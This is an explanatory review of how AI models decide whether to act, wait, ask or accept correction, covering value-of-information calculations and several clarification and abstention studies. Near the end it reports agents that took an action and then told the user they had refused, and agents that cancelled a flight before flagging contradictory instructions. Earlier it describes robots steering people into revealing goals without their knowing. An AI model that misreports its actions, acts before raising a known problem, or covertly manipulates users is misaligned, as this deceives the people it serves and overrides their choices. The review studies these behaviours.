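Economists have studied a similar choice about whether to build a development that would destroy a natural area (Arrow and Fisher, 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*; Henry, 1974, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*). If people will know more later about how valuable the area will be, building now has a hidden disadvantage because it removes the chance to use that knowledge. Waiting can therefore be right even if building now looks worthwhile on average and waiting has drawbacks. The OECD uses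 the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

In the kitchen example, suppose for now that the assistant can only steep tea, grind coffee or wait, without using the kettle. It still gives tea a probability of 0.45, coffee 0.40 and juice 0.15, so steeping now saves 3 seconds on average. The user's next move will reveal the drink, but if the assistant waits for it, any help it then gives saves 20 seconds less. Someone who wants tea or coffee still saves 80 − 20 = 60 seconds, and the assistant leaves a juice drinker alone, which saves no time. Waiting therefore saves 0.85 × 60 = 51 seconds on average.

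If the user's next move revealed nothing, steeping after the delay would be worth 3 − 20 = −17 seconds, and grinding −24. After waiting, the assistant would do best not to help, which is worth 0, so it should steep the tea now, which is worth 3. The 51 seconds that waiting is worth therefore come entirely from what the assistant learns. With that information, waiting is better than steeping now unless the delay reduces the value of helping by more than 76.5 seconds.

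*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay helps only if the later decision will be better informed or the action itself will become more beneficial. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. But an assistant's early help may prompt the user to correct it, so acting can also be a way to learn what the user wants.

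### Boiling the kettle while waiting

If the assistant can also boil the kettle but can still take only one helpful action, boiling it now is worth 49.5 seconds. Waiting is worth slightly more, at 51 seconds, but only because the delay reduces its value by less than about 22 seconds.

Without the one-action limit, the assistant doesn't have to choose between tea and coffee right away. Both need hot water, so it can switch on the kettle, see what the user does next, and then finish the right drink. Suppose this saves 80 seconds, the same as making that drink from the start. Suppose too that the kettle takes more than 20 seconds to boil, so the assistant loses no time by waiting to see the user's next move. A user who wants juice still loses 10 seconds. The average saving is then 0.85 × 80 − 0.15 × 10 = 66.5 seconds, only 1.5 less than if the assistant had known the drink all along.

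So keeping options open can mean doing more at the start. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, build this into their definition. Let x̂ be the first choice that leaves the most freedom later. The irreversibility effect holds if a decision-maker who expects to learn more makes a first choice at least as close to x̂ as one who expects to learn less:

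|x(more learning) − x̂| ≤ |x(less learning) − x̂|

When an early choice sets a lower limit on later ones, as with land that people cannot restore, x̂ is zero, so the flexible choice is to do nothing. When it sets an upper limit, x̂ is the largest amount. For example, the water in the kettle limits how many cups the assistant can make. If the assistant will soon find out whether the user wants one cup or three, boiling enough for three keeps both options open.

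Economists disagree about how general the effect is. It holds for all-or-nothing decisions like the one in the kitchen. Earlier work found many apparent exceptions when people choose how much to do and the benefits do not rise in a straight line. Narain and colleagues argue that most of these are not exceptions under their definition, and that the two remaining cases are probably unimportant in practice.

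A useful first step can also make it sensible to take more risk with further planning. *Situated Planning with Soft Goals* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2026) considers a planner with time for only one of two searches. The safe search is certain to find a plan with a cost of 15. The risky search has an even chance of finding a plan with a cost of 5 or finding nothing, and having no plan has a cost of 100. The safe search is better, because the risky one has an expected cost of 52.5. But if the planner already has a plan with a cost of 20 that it can still use afterwards, the expected cost of the risky search falls to 12.5 and it becomes the better choice. Similarly, an assistant that has already boiled the water has less to lose if its search for a better way to help fails.

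### When "reversible steps first" is the wrong rule

The kettle example suggests taking reversible steps early and delaying irreversible ones. This rule often works because a wrong step does little harm if it is easy to undo. But Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Even if the assistant empties the kettle, a user who wanted juice has still lost 10 seconds.

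The rule fails when doing nothing is also irreversible. In the airport example, boarding the train rules out the taxi, but a traveller who stays on the platform to avoid an irreversible action will miss the train while the program is still planning. The same applies in the kitchen if the water is already hot and the user is about to leave and will go without a drink unless the assistant starts one now. Waiting for the user's next move then gains nothing, so steeping tea is better if it still saves even 3 seconds on average, although the assistant can't undo it.

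The rule can also fail when a step is reversible but undoing it takes too long. The traveller could get off the train and go back for a taxi, but would then arrive too late. Elboher and colleagues use this case to explain why even a reversible action can rule out other plans. Similarly, the program can always leave a tar pit, but doing so takes as long as examining 1,000 positions. An assistant therefore needs to know how long undoing a step would take, and whether the other plans would still be possible afterwards.

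Small steps can also add up to a commitment. Suppose the assistant has ruled out juice and now assigns a probability of 0.53 to tea and 0.47 to coffee. Preparing tea takes six steps, such as fetching the pot and measuring the leaves. Each step saves 10 seconds if the user wants tea and takes 10 seconds to undo if the user wants coffee. Each step therefore saves about 0.6 seconds on average and is easy to reverse, so the rule allows all six. But if the user then reaches for the coffee, the assistant needs a minute to undo its work. If the user has only 50 seconds to spare, the six steps together have ruled out coffee, although no single step would have.

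To avoid this, the assistant should add up how long it would take to undo everything it has done so far and compare the total with the time the user has left. After five steps the total is 50 seconds, so coffee is only just possible. The sixth step would rule it out, and that loss outweighs the 0.6 seconds the step gains, so the assistant should stop and wait for the user's next move.

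## When should the assistant ask, keep watching, or act and be corrected?

Instead of waiting for the user's next move, the assistant could ask, "Tea, coffee or juice?" To decide whether to ask, it can compare how well it expects to help after hearing the answer with how well it expects to help now. The difference is the value of information, which is how much an answer or observation is expected to improve the chosen action, before subtracting the time and effort of getting it. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Howard.

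### What an answer is worth

As before, U(b) is the expected value of the best action under belief b. A question q has several possible answers, and each answer y would change the belief to b_y. The value of the question is:

VOI(q) = sum over answers of [P(y) × U(b_y)] − U(b)

If the kitchen assistant can take only one helpful action, knowing the drink raises the average saving from 49.5 to 68 seconds. A truthful answer therefore saves the user another 18.5 seconds on average. The assistant should ask only if the question takes less time than that, including the time the user needs to listen, reply and get back to what they were doing.

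Other questions are worth less. The table compares their value with how much the assistant would learn from the answers, measured in bits. A yes-or-no question provides one bit of information when both answers are equally likely.

| Question | Information | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Which drink do you want? | 1.46 bits | 18.5 seconds |
| Do you want tea? | 0.99 bits | 9.5 seconds |
| Do you want a hot drink? | 0.61 bits | 1.5 seconds |
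| Did you sleep badly? | 0.34 bits | 0 seconds |
| Which of these four biscuits do you want? | 2 bits | 0 seconds |

The question about sleep is informative but useless. Suppose the answer shifted the assistant's belief towards tea or coffee by as much as the first of its two 3-second calculations did. Boiling the kettle would still be the best action either way. The question about biscuits provides the most information if its four possible answers are equally likely, but it has no value if the user is going to fetch the biscuit anyway. An assistant that always chose the most informative question would ask about biscuits first.

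These values assume that the user answers truthfully and that the assistant understands the answers. If the assistant gets the wrong drink from one answer in ten, because the user is distracted or the assistant mishears, the first question is worth about 9.5 seconds, roughly half as much as before.

### Asking until the assistant is sure

Many assistants keep asking until their uncertainty falls below a fixed level. Suppose the kitchen assistant asks whenever the leading drink has a probability below 0.8. It will ask now, even if the user is on the phone and an interruption would delay them by 30 seconds. If its belief were 0.8 for tea and 0.2 for coffee, it would not ask. But making the right drink saves 80 seconds and boiling the kettle saves 60, so an answer would then save 20 seconds, slightly more than it would now.

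A fixed level also does not account for how much is at stake. If every saving and loss in the kitchen were ten times as large, the answer would be worth 185 seconds, but the assistant would still stop asking at 0.8. The bounds in sequential testing account for the stakes only when someone calculates them from the losses from delay and from mistakes.

Dong and colleagues built a language-model assistant that weighs each question against a price. At each turn, the program:

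1. gives each of the user's possible intentions a probability;
2. considers a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no;
3. predicts how a user with each intention would answer;
4. works out the best action after each answer, and so the value of each question;
5. asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the price, or acts if no question is worth its price.

They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In two guessing games, the program had to identify one of 100 animals (worth 1 point) or one of 15 medical conditions (worth 10 points). In the third task, it had to use five of a user's past flight choices to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the fourth, it had to buy a product based on a request that left out details such as size or colour.

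Two test games show the effect of the stakes. In both, each question deducted 0.05 points. In the animal game, the program that calculated the value of each question stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca with only 55% confidence. The program that waited for 90% confidence asked 17 questions and made the same guess. In the medical game, the program that waited for 90% confidence stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the other program asked four more and changed its answer.

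Dong and colleagues compared their method with asking no questions, asking a fixed number, asking until the model reached a set level of confidence, and letting the model decide when to ask. They report that their method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the number of questions and the confidence level for each task. The table shows the combined score for the two guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash at different penalties per question.

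| Price per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asking nothing) |

With the highest penalty per question, the method did worse than asking nothing. It asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, so with accurate estimates this should not have happened on average. It probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for medical conditions than for animals, and a diagnosis was worth ten times as many points, so errors there would have had a large effect. The method also lost narrowly in a few other cases. In the shopping task with a penalty of 0.05 per question, for example, one model scored 0.52 with the method and 0.54 without asking anything.

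The method removes the need to tune a threshold, but someone still has to decide how many points to award for a correct diagnosis and how many to deduct for each question. Dong and colleagues deducted the same number for every question, although a fifth interruption may annoy people more than the first. No live users took part, and the method relied on a language model to predict how users would answer. It also looks only one question ahead, so, like the assistant that ran one calculation at a time, it can stop when no single question is worth the points deducted for it but two together would be.

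### Using the answers

An answer has no value if the assistant cannot use it to choose a better action. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later*, found that weaker language models have this problem. The study used a version of Battleship in which a captain must sink ships hidden on a 64-square board. On each turn, the captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner who can see the whole board. Each game allowed up to 40 shots and 15 questions.

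Grand and colleagues wrote a program to help language models play as captain. It samples many boards that fit what the captain has seen, and uses them to estimate the chance of a hit on each square. It also allows for the partner answering wrongly one time in ten. The captain asks a question if:

0.95 × (best chance of a hit after the answer) > best chance of a hit now

If the best shot has a 50% chance of hitting and a question would raise that to 60% on average, the captain asks, because 0.95 × 60% is 57%, which is more than 50%. If the question would raise it only to 52%, the captain shoots, because 0.95 × 52% is 49.4%. The factor of 0.95 slightly favours acting now.

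The program could also choose the most informative of several questions the model proposed. This alone raised the scores of the weaker models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the program also decided when to ask and used the answers to choose the shots, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and it beat human players in 82% of comparisons on the same boards.

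Grand and colleagues also recorded 126 games between 42 people. The people and GPT-5 asked only about eight of their 15 questions, some early in the game and the rest later. The weaker models used nearly all of theirs, mostly at the start, until the rule above spread them out. People may have stopped asking too soon, since pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). But the score did not count the time and effort of asking, so people who valued their time may have been right to leave some questions unused.

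The experiment is only a partial guide for an assistant. The captain was trying to find ships, not to work out what the partner wanted. A partner in a game also expects questions, but someone making a drink may not.

### Watching for a revealing move

Watching takes none of the user's attention, but it can take longer than asking. When only one helpful action is available, a question that takes 5 seconds of the user's time saves a net 68 − 5 = 63 seconds. Waiting for a move that reveals the drink saves 51 seconds, as in the previous section, because the help comes later. If the assistant can boil the kettle while it watches and then finish the right drink, it saves 66.5 seconds. Asking before it starts is then worthwhile only if the question takes less than 1.5 seconds of the user's time.

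This assumes that the user's next move will reveal the drink, but the next move might only be to fetch a spoon. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have a robot choose its own actions so that the person's next move is likely to be revealing. They look for critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. They score each situation by adding up the differences between every pair of goals:

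M = sum over pairs of goals of D(next actions under one goal, next actions under the other)

D can be any measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. One simple choice is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two goals. When the user in the kitchen was about to take a mug or a glass, the probability of taking the mug was 0.9 if they wanted tea, 0.8 if they wanted coffee and 0.3 if they wanted juice. The differences between the pairs of goals are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, so M, their sum, is 1.2. If the mug is already out and the water is hot, the user's next step is to get the tea, coffee or juice. They get the one they want with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05. Each of the three pairs of goals now differs by 0.85, so M is 2.55.

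Boiling the kettle therefore helps with both hot drinks and brings the user sooner to the step that distinguishes them. Ghose and colleagues' robot works similarly. It looks several moves ahead and chooses steps that suit many recipes and lead to an informative choice by the person. For instance, it might fetch a spoon, which suits both a parfait and oatmeal, and leave the person to choose between sugar and salt.

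In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, this robot and its partner needed 0.7 extra steps. Pairs needed 7.0 extra steps when the robot chose actions mainly for how much information they would provide, and 11.0 when it inferred the dish from the person's actions without trying to steer them. The information-seeking robot often took steps specific to one dish before it knew which dish the person was making.

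The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit for an assistant that is free to watch. The robot and the person took turns and neither could choose to wait, so the robot had to act even when it had no basis for choosing an action. The simulated people also never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues tested the method on a real robot with two recipes, where it took one extra step on one recipe and three on the other, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives, but one of the researchers played the cook.

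### Users who act to be understood

The user can also choose actions that reveal what they want, and the assistant can learn to expect this. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building example, the "side" shape needs the next block at the side, while the "flexible" shape also allows it on top. If a robot treats each block the person places only as a step in the task, and initially gives the side shape a probability of 0.2, a person who wants that shape cannot stop the robot from building the wrong one.

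Lazarski and Fisac show that one round of adjustment can solve the problem:

1. The user predicts how this literal-minded robot would respond to each block. Someone who wants the flexible shape now prefers the top, because that rules out the other shape and makes a mistake by the robot less likely.
2. The robot then assumes that the user has reasoned this way, so it reads a block at the side as a signal for the side shape.

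They prove that further rounds are unnecessary if no two goals share a best signal and sending these signals has no downside for the user. A perfectly rational user and robot then do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. A program can check these conditions quickly, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of user actions times the number of robot actions.

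A robot that expects signals may see one that the user did not intend. Suppose 20% of users want the side shape and 80% want the flexible one, and users who are not trying to signal choose between equally good positions at random. Half of those who want the flexible shape will put the block at the side, and the robot will wrongly conclude that they want the side shape. It will be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the literal robot. If everyone signals, the robot that expects signals is never wrong. The two robots are equally accurate when half of the people who want the flexible shape signal and the other half choose at random.

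Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals gives users more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. Anyone who learns what each position means can get the shape they want, whereas some users of the literal-minded robot have no way to get theirs. This is a good reason to use such a robot with people who will work with it often, but a weaker one for first-time users, who haven't learned the signals. Lazarski and Fisac tested the idea by calculation, not with people, so they do not show how quickly users would learn.

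### Does probing burden or manipulate people?

Questions take effort to answer, and Dong and colleagues warn that an assistant that asks too often may frustrate people and lose their trust. Their method limits this burden by applying a penalty to each question, but this works only if the penalty is set correctly and the assistant does not overestimate how useful the answers will be. An assistant trying to resolve its uncertainty may also ask for sensitive information, such as medical symptoms, and a penalty based on the user's time does not protect their privacy. Dong and colleagues therefore say that users should be able to decline a question or tell the assistant to go ahead without an answer, and that assistants should collect as little personal data as possible.

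Ghose and colleagues present revealing actions partly as a way to spare people from follow-up questions. But users can't refuse a probe they don't notice, as they could a question. The second experiment shows that the technique can work even on someone who is trying to keep their goal secret. A robot played hide-and-seek against another robot, controlled by a person with a secret route. The seeker came into view so that the hider would flee towards an informative spot, then moved out of sight to see where the hider went next. In a real-world test with a researcher controlling the hider, the seeker caught it in 27 time steps on average, at least 24 fewer than with the alternatives.

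One reply is that an assistant shares the user's goal, so what it learns helps the user. In the cooking task, the robot mostly gathers things the person is likely to need, and the person reveals a choice that would have become obvious a few steps later. This reply is convincing when the robot's action is useful in itself, but it fails if the assistant makes the task harder in order to learn something, for example by hiding the mugs to see whether the user looks for one.

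A practical test is whether the action would still make sense if the assistant already knew what the user wanted. Boiling the kettle passes the test whether the user wants tea or coffee, but hiding the mugs fails for every drink. The assistant can also say what it is doing so the user can object. Neither safeguard fully prevents early help from changing what an undecided user chooses.

### Acting and being corrected

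If the assistant reaches for the tea caddy, a user who wants coffee can say so. The action then works like a question that the user has to answer only when the assistant is wrong. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes REVOIR, a language-model assistant that takes this into account. It compares two values:

value of acting = value of the help now + expected value of helping again after a correction − expected cost of the correction

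value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer

REVOIR asks only if asking has the higher value. It estimates these values with a language model, which proposes possible meanings of the request, predicts what a user who meant each one would say, and scores the help that would follow. If the user cannot correct the assistant, the estimates omit the terms for corrections. Like Dong and colleagues' method, REVOIR looks only one step ahead.

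The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed more than once. The assistant's first answer was final in one version of the test, while a simulated user could correct it in the other. Each of REVOIR's messages had a word limit, and messages within the limit carried no penalty. The table shows results with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored from 0 to 1.

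| Method | Final answer: questions | Score | Correctable answer: questions | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, large word budget | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| Maximise information, large word budget | 9.1 | 0.54 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.54 |

When users could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions and scored slightly higher. Even the total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9 with the large budget, though it rose slightly with the small one. The method that asked until its uncertainty was low asked far more questions when corrections were possible, because it could not account for how little effort a correction might take.

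The differences in score are small, but there was little room for improvement. The same model scored 0.49 when it answered immediately and 0.62 when it saw the correct answer and only had to rephrase it. With a medium budget, the method that maximised information scored 0.58, slightly above REVOIR's best of 0.57, but it needed almost twice as many questions and corrections.

A second test used a simulated household where the assistant cooked for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56% for new users. A model trained to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without any example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

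The cooking result is good evidence that an assistant can learn more from fewer questions, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the rule for when to ask, because REVOIR also tracked its beliefs about different preferences separately, which helped substantially. The users in both tests were simulated. In the cooking test, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started to cook, so this test provides no evidence about corrections.

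### When acting first is the cheaper question

Suppose a question costs the user c seconds and a correction costs k seconds, including any work that the assistant has to undo. If the assistant's first guess is right with probability p, and the user corrects every mistake, acting first costs the user less than asking when:

(1 − p) × k < c

The assistant puts the probability that the user wants tea at 0.45. If a correction takes 6 seconds, reaching for the caddy delays the user by 0.55 × 6 = 3.3 seconds on average, which is less than the 5 seconds a question would take. If the assistant were 90% sure, acting first would be better even if a correction took almost 50 seconds. Acting first therefore makes most sense when a correction is quick or the assistant is probably right.

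The user also has to notice the mistake. Suppose they overlook one wrong start in ten, and the assistant goes on to steep a pot of tea. A coffee drinker then loses 140 seconds compared with getting the right help, and a juice drinker loses 60. Acting first now takes about 9.5 seconds of the user's time on average, so the assistant should ask.

A small check of REVOIR's simulated user suggests that people overlook some mistakes. People read recorded conversations, along with a description of what the user had meant, and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied the user. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, and six of those ten conflicted with the description. An assistant that relies on corrections may therefore get fewer of them from real people than from the simulated user, and may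 mistake silence for approval.

The harm from an uncorrected mistake matters most when nobody can undo it. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure which of two files the user wants to delete, and deleting the wrong one would destroy an hour's work. Acting first would lose the user 180 seconds of work on average (5% of an hour), so a 5-second question is clearly better. The assistant may get the same information by highlighting the file it is about to delete. But it has to wait long enough for the user to object, and if the harm would be serious, it should wait for a clear "yes".

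## Do language-model assistants strike this balance unaided?

REVOIR and the assistant built by Dong and colleagues both get their estimates from a language model, but they use a separate rule to determine when to ask the user. Without such a rule, the model has to choose how long to reason, whether to ask, and whether to act. It can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, it might reason for a minute about the best way to brew tea without noticing that the user may want coffee.

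### How long to reason

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and every extra token adds to the delay. The simplest way to limit this is to set an effort level, such as "low" or "high", or a maximum number of tokens in advance. Like a contract algorithm, the model then gets its limit before anyone knows how hard the question is. A program could instead check the model's current answer at intervals and stop the model once the answer no longer changes, though that answer can still be wrong.

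Training can also teach a model to stop by itself. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, adapted the value of computation into a reward for each piece of reasoning:

reward = ln P(right answer | question, reasoning) − ln P(right answer | question) − price × number of tokens

If the reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the first two terms come to 1.39. With a penalty of, say, 0.01 per token, 100 tokens of reasoning would score 0.39 and 200 tokens would score -0.61. The model writes four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers train it on those that score above the average for that question, repeating the process for five rounds.

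The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic.

| Method | Tokens of reasoning | Accuracy (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 46% |
| Reason after seeing examples | 254 | 56% |
| Train on reasoning that led to right answers | 215 | 62% |
| Train with a price per token | 146 | 64% |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 270 | 61% |

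The two trained models did not differ measurably in accuracy, but the one penalized for each token wrote 32% less. On a smaller Llama model, this training made reasoning up to 50% shorter on questions the original model could answer immediately than on the others. The instruction-tuned version, the closest to an ordinary assistant, wrote the most and did not adjust its length well to the difficulty of the question. The trained model doesn't calculate the value of reasoning while the user waits, because it has already learned in training how much to reason, much as Russell and Subramanian proposed.

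Later tests also found small returns from extra computation. In one of the REVOIR experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote several drafts, voted on whether to ask a question, and then picked the best draft. Increasing the number of drafts from five to 20 raised token use from 19,000 to 74,000, but the score only from 0.545 to 0.564. With 15 drafts, the score was 0.548. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate graphical interfaces, using timed tasks built around human-verification checks. Removing limits on retries raised success only from 82.2% to 83.6%, while tasks took 3.7 times as long.

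De Sabbata and colleagues' reward also does not encourage an assistant to notice when a question has two meanings, because it measures how much reasoning helps to answer the question as the user put it.

### Whether more reasoning leads to better questions

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tested whether reasoning for longer leads a model to notice more ambiguity and ask about it, using the ambiguous factual questions described in the previous section. GPT-5.4-mini ran at five effort levels, from none to "xhigh", and decided for itself when to ask and when to answer. Above the "low" level it asked very few questions. Its answers improved only a little with effort, and not steadily. REVOIR, using the same model, asked more questions and gave better answers.

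The researchers conclude that the model spent its extra reasoning on writing a better answer instead of considering whether it needed more information. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly, for example by telling the model to consider both options before deciding.

Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning limits of 1,024 to 12,288 tokens, asked few questions under any method, and almost none when the user could correct it. Asking less in that case may be sensible, since corrections make questions less valuable, but the model asked so few questions anyway that the drop is weak evidence of good judgement. Unaided, Llama 3.1 8B asked more questions when the user could correct it, averaging 4.5 compared with 3.8 when its answer was final.

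With some reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering immediately than with any method that asked questions, because its answers covered several meanings at once. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. The scoring ignored length, so it did not penalize the time the user would spend reading the list. A model that asks less as it reasons more is therefore not always making a mistake, though GPT-5.4-mini's lower scores suggest that GPT-5.4-mini was.

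The timing of an agent's questions can matter as much as their number. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gave each of two models 100 software projects with incomplete requirements. In one version, the models asked all their questions before writing code, and in the other they could alternate between asking and coding. For one model, 30 projects succeeded only when it asked first and seven only when it could alternate. For the other model, the figures were 29 and three.

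Alternating also gave the agents a harder job, because they had to revise existing code when an answer changed an assumption, so this is weaker evidence against starting early than it looks. The paper recommends that agents keep a record of the requirements and update their plans and checks after each answer. Until agents can do this reliably, an assistant that starts early may learn that the user wants coffee and still carry on making parts of the tea, a risk that the kitchen example leaves out.

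### Training a model to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train models to ask better questions with a method called CIGAsk. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a question about a table or a text. It can reason, answer, or ask up to three questions of its own. GPT-4o plays the user and knows the intended meaning.
2. After each reply, a frozen copy of the model from before this training estimates the probability of the right answer twice, once with the reply and once without it. The more the reply raises that probability, the higher the reward for asking.
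3. When the model answers, it earns a score for how closely its words match the right answer. It gains 0.3 if it asked about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 if it failed to ask about an ambiguous one or asked about a clear one.
4. The model makes five attempts at each question, and training makes the choices that scored well more likely.

The reward in step 2 is:

reward = 0.3 × ln[P(right answer | with the reply) / P(right answer | without the reply)]

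The method limits the logarithm to between −0.5 and 2. In the kitchen, if the user wants coffee and the reply to "Tea, coffee or juice?" raises the probability of coffee from 0.40 to 0.95, the question scores 0.26. If the assistant asks, "Can you tell me more?" and the user says, "I'd like a drink," the probability stays at 0.40 and the question scores 0.

The main test used 1,952 questions about financial tables. In one, the user wanted an amount but didn't say which of two years they meant. A model the researchers had only prompted asked for more context, learned nothing new and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure. The table shows how often different versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 asked for clarification, and how closely their answers matched the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

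| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose, no training | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Full CIGAsk training | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |
| Without the reward for useful replies | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| Without the ambiguity bonus | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Without either | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |

Before training, the model asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. The ambiguity bonus mainly taught it when to ask, and the reward for useful replies improved its clarifying questions. When the model in training scored its own clarifying questions, instead of a frozen copy scoring them, the final score fell to 0.61 and it asked about only 23% of the ambiguous questions.

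Even after full training, the model would interrupt users too often in ordinary use. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. In a typical batch of 100, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous questions and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about 60% of its interruptions would be unnecessary. It asked less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions outside its training data, doing so for 6% and 9% of them.

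*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for agents that carry out tasks with software tools. A separate small model monitors the agent and decides after each tool call whether to ask the user a question. Its reward is the change in the log-probability of the user's true goal between the moment before the question and the moment after the reply, divided by the goal's length in tokens. The reward is zero if the model asks nothing and negative if a question lowers that probability. The method therefore needs no labels marking which requests are ambiguous.

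They tested it on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with five different agents. The average success rate was 23.6% without questions and 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model almost five times as large asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was slightly lower than without questions.

Missing information was only part of the problem. Qwen3-8B, one of the agents, succeeded only 18% of the time even when it received the user's complete goal at the start. It succeeded 15.4% of the time with the vague request and 17.8% with the trained questioner, so better questions could hardly have helped it any more. In another test, raising the limit on questions increased success from about 15% to over 21%, but success levelled off or fell at still higher limits. Deng and colleagues suggest that unnecessary conversation distracts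 the agent.

Both methods reward the model for learning the answer or the goal, not for choosing a better action. This matters little when the task is to give one exact figure, but it could teach a household assistant to ask questions that don't change what it does.

### Whether to act at all

An agent may also need to refuse, or to stop and ask, because going ahead would be harmful or impossible. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, and the agent should carry out one and abstain from the other. In one pair, the task is to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The agent should abstain when the file is dated 2024 but the official register lists the approved version as being from 2025.

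An agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. To abstain, the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification, not just stop. The table shows three of the 17 models and the average.

| Model | Both tasks right | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 90.5% | 65.4% |
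| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 91.7% | 43.6% |
| Average of all 17 | 45.7% | 80.6% | 59.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that abstained correctly more often than it acted correctly. On the ambiguous requests, which are closest to the kitchen example, the best model, GLM-5, got both tasks right in 53% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the overall leader, did so in 33%.

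The models were no more cautious when a mistake could do more harm. They abstained correctly 58.5% of the time when the task would change something and 61.8% when it only required information. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it took the action and then told the user that it had refused.

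More investigation would not have fixed most of these errors. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign. More capable models were not reliably better at stopping. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved by abstaining more accurately, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

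The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current models may do better. The test also counts every wrong start as a failure, even if a real user could correct it in seconds, so it is a better guide to irreversible actions, such as sending money, than to first drafts.

### How often deployed coding agents ask

Coding agents provide the best evidence from everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. This suggests it has some sense of when it needs help, which the tests of GPT-5.4-mini did not show. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features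 such as a planning mode may affect the figures.

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague request, while 35%, the largest share, were to offer a choice between approaches. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users interrupted more often than new users (in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5%), but they also more often let the agent work without approving each step.

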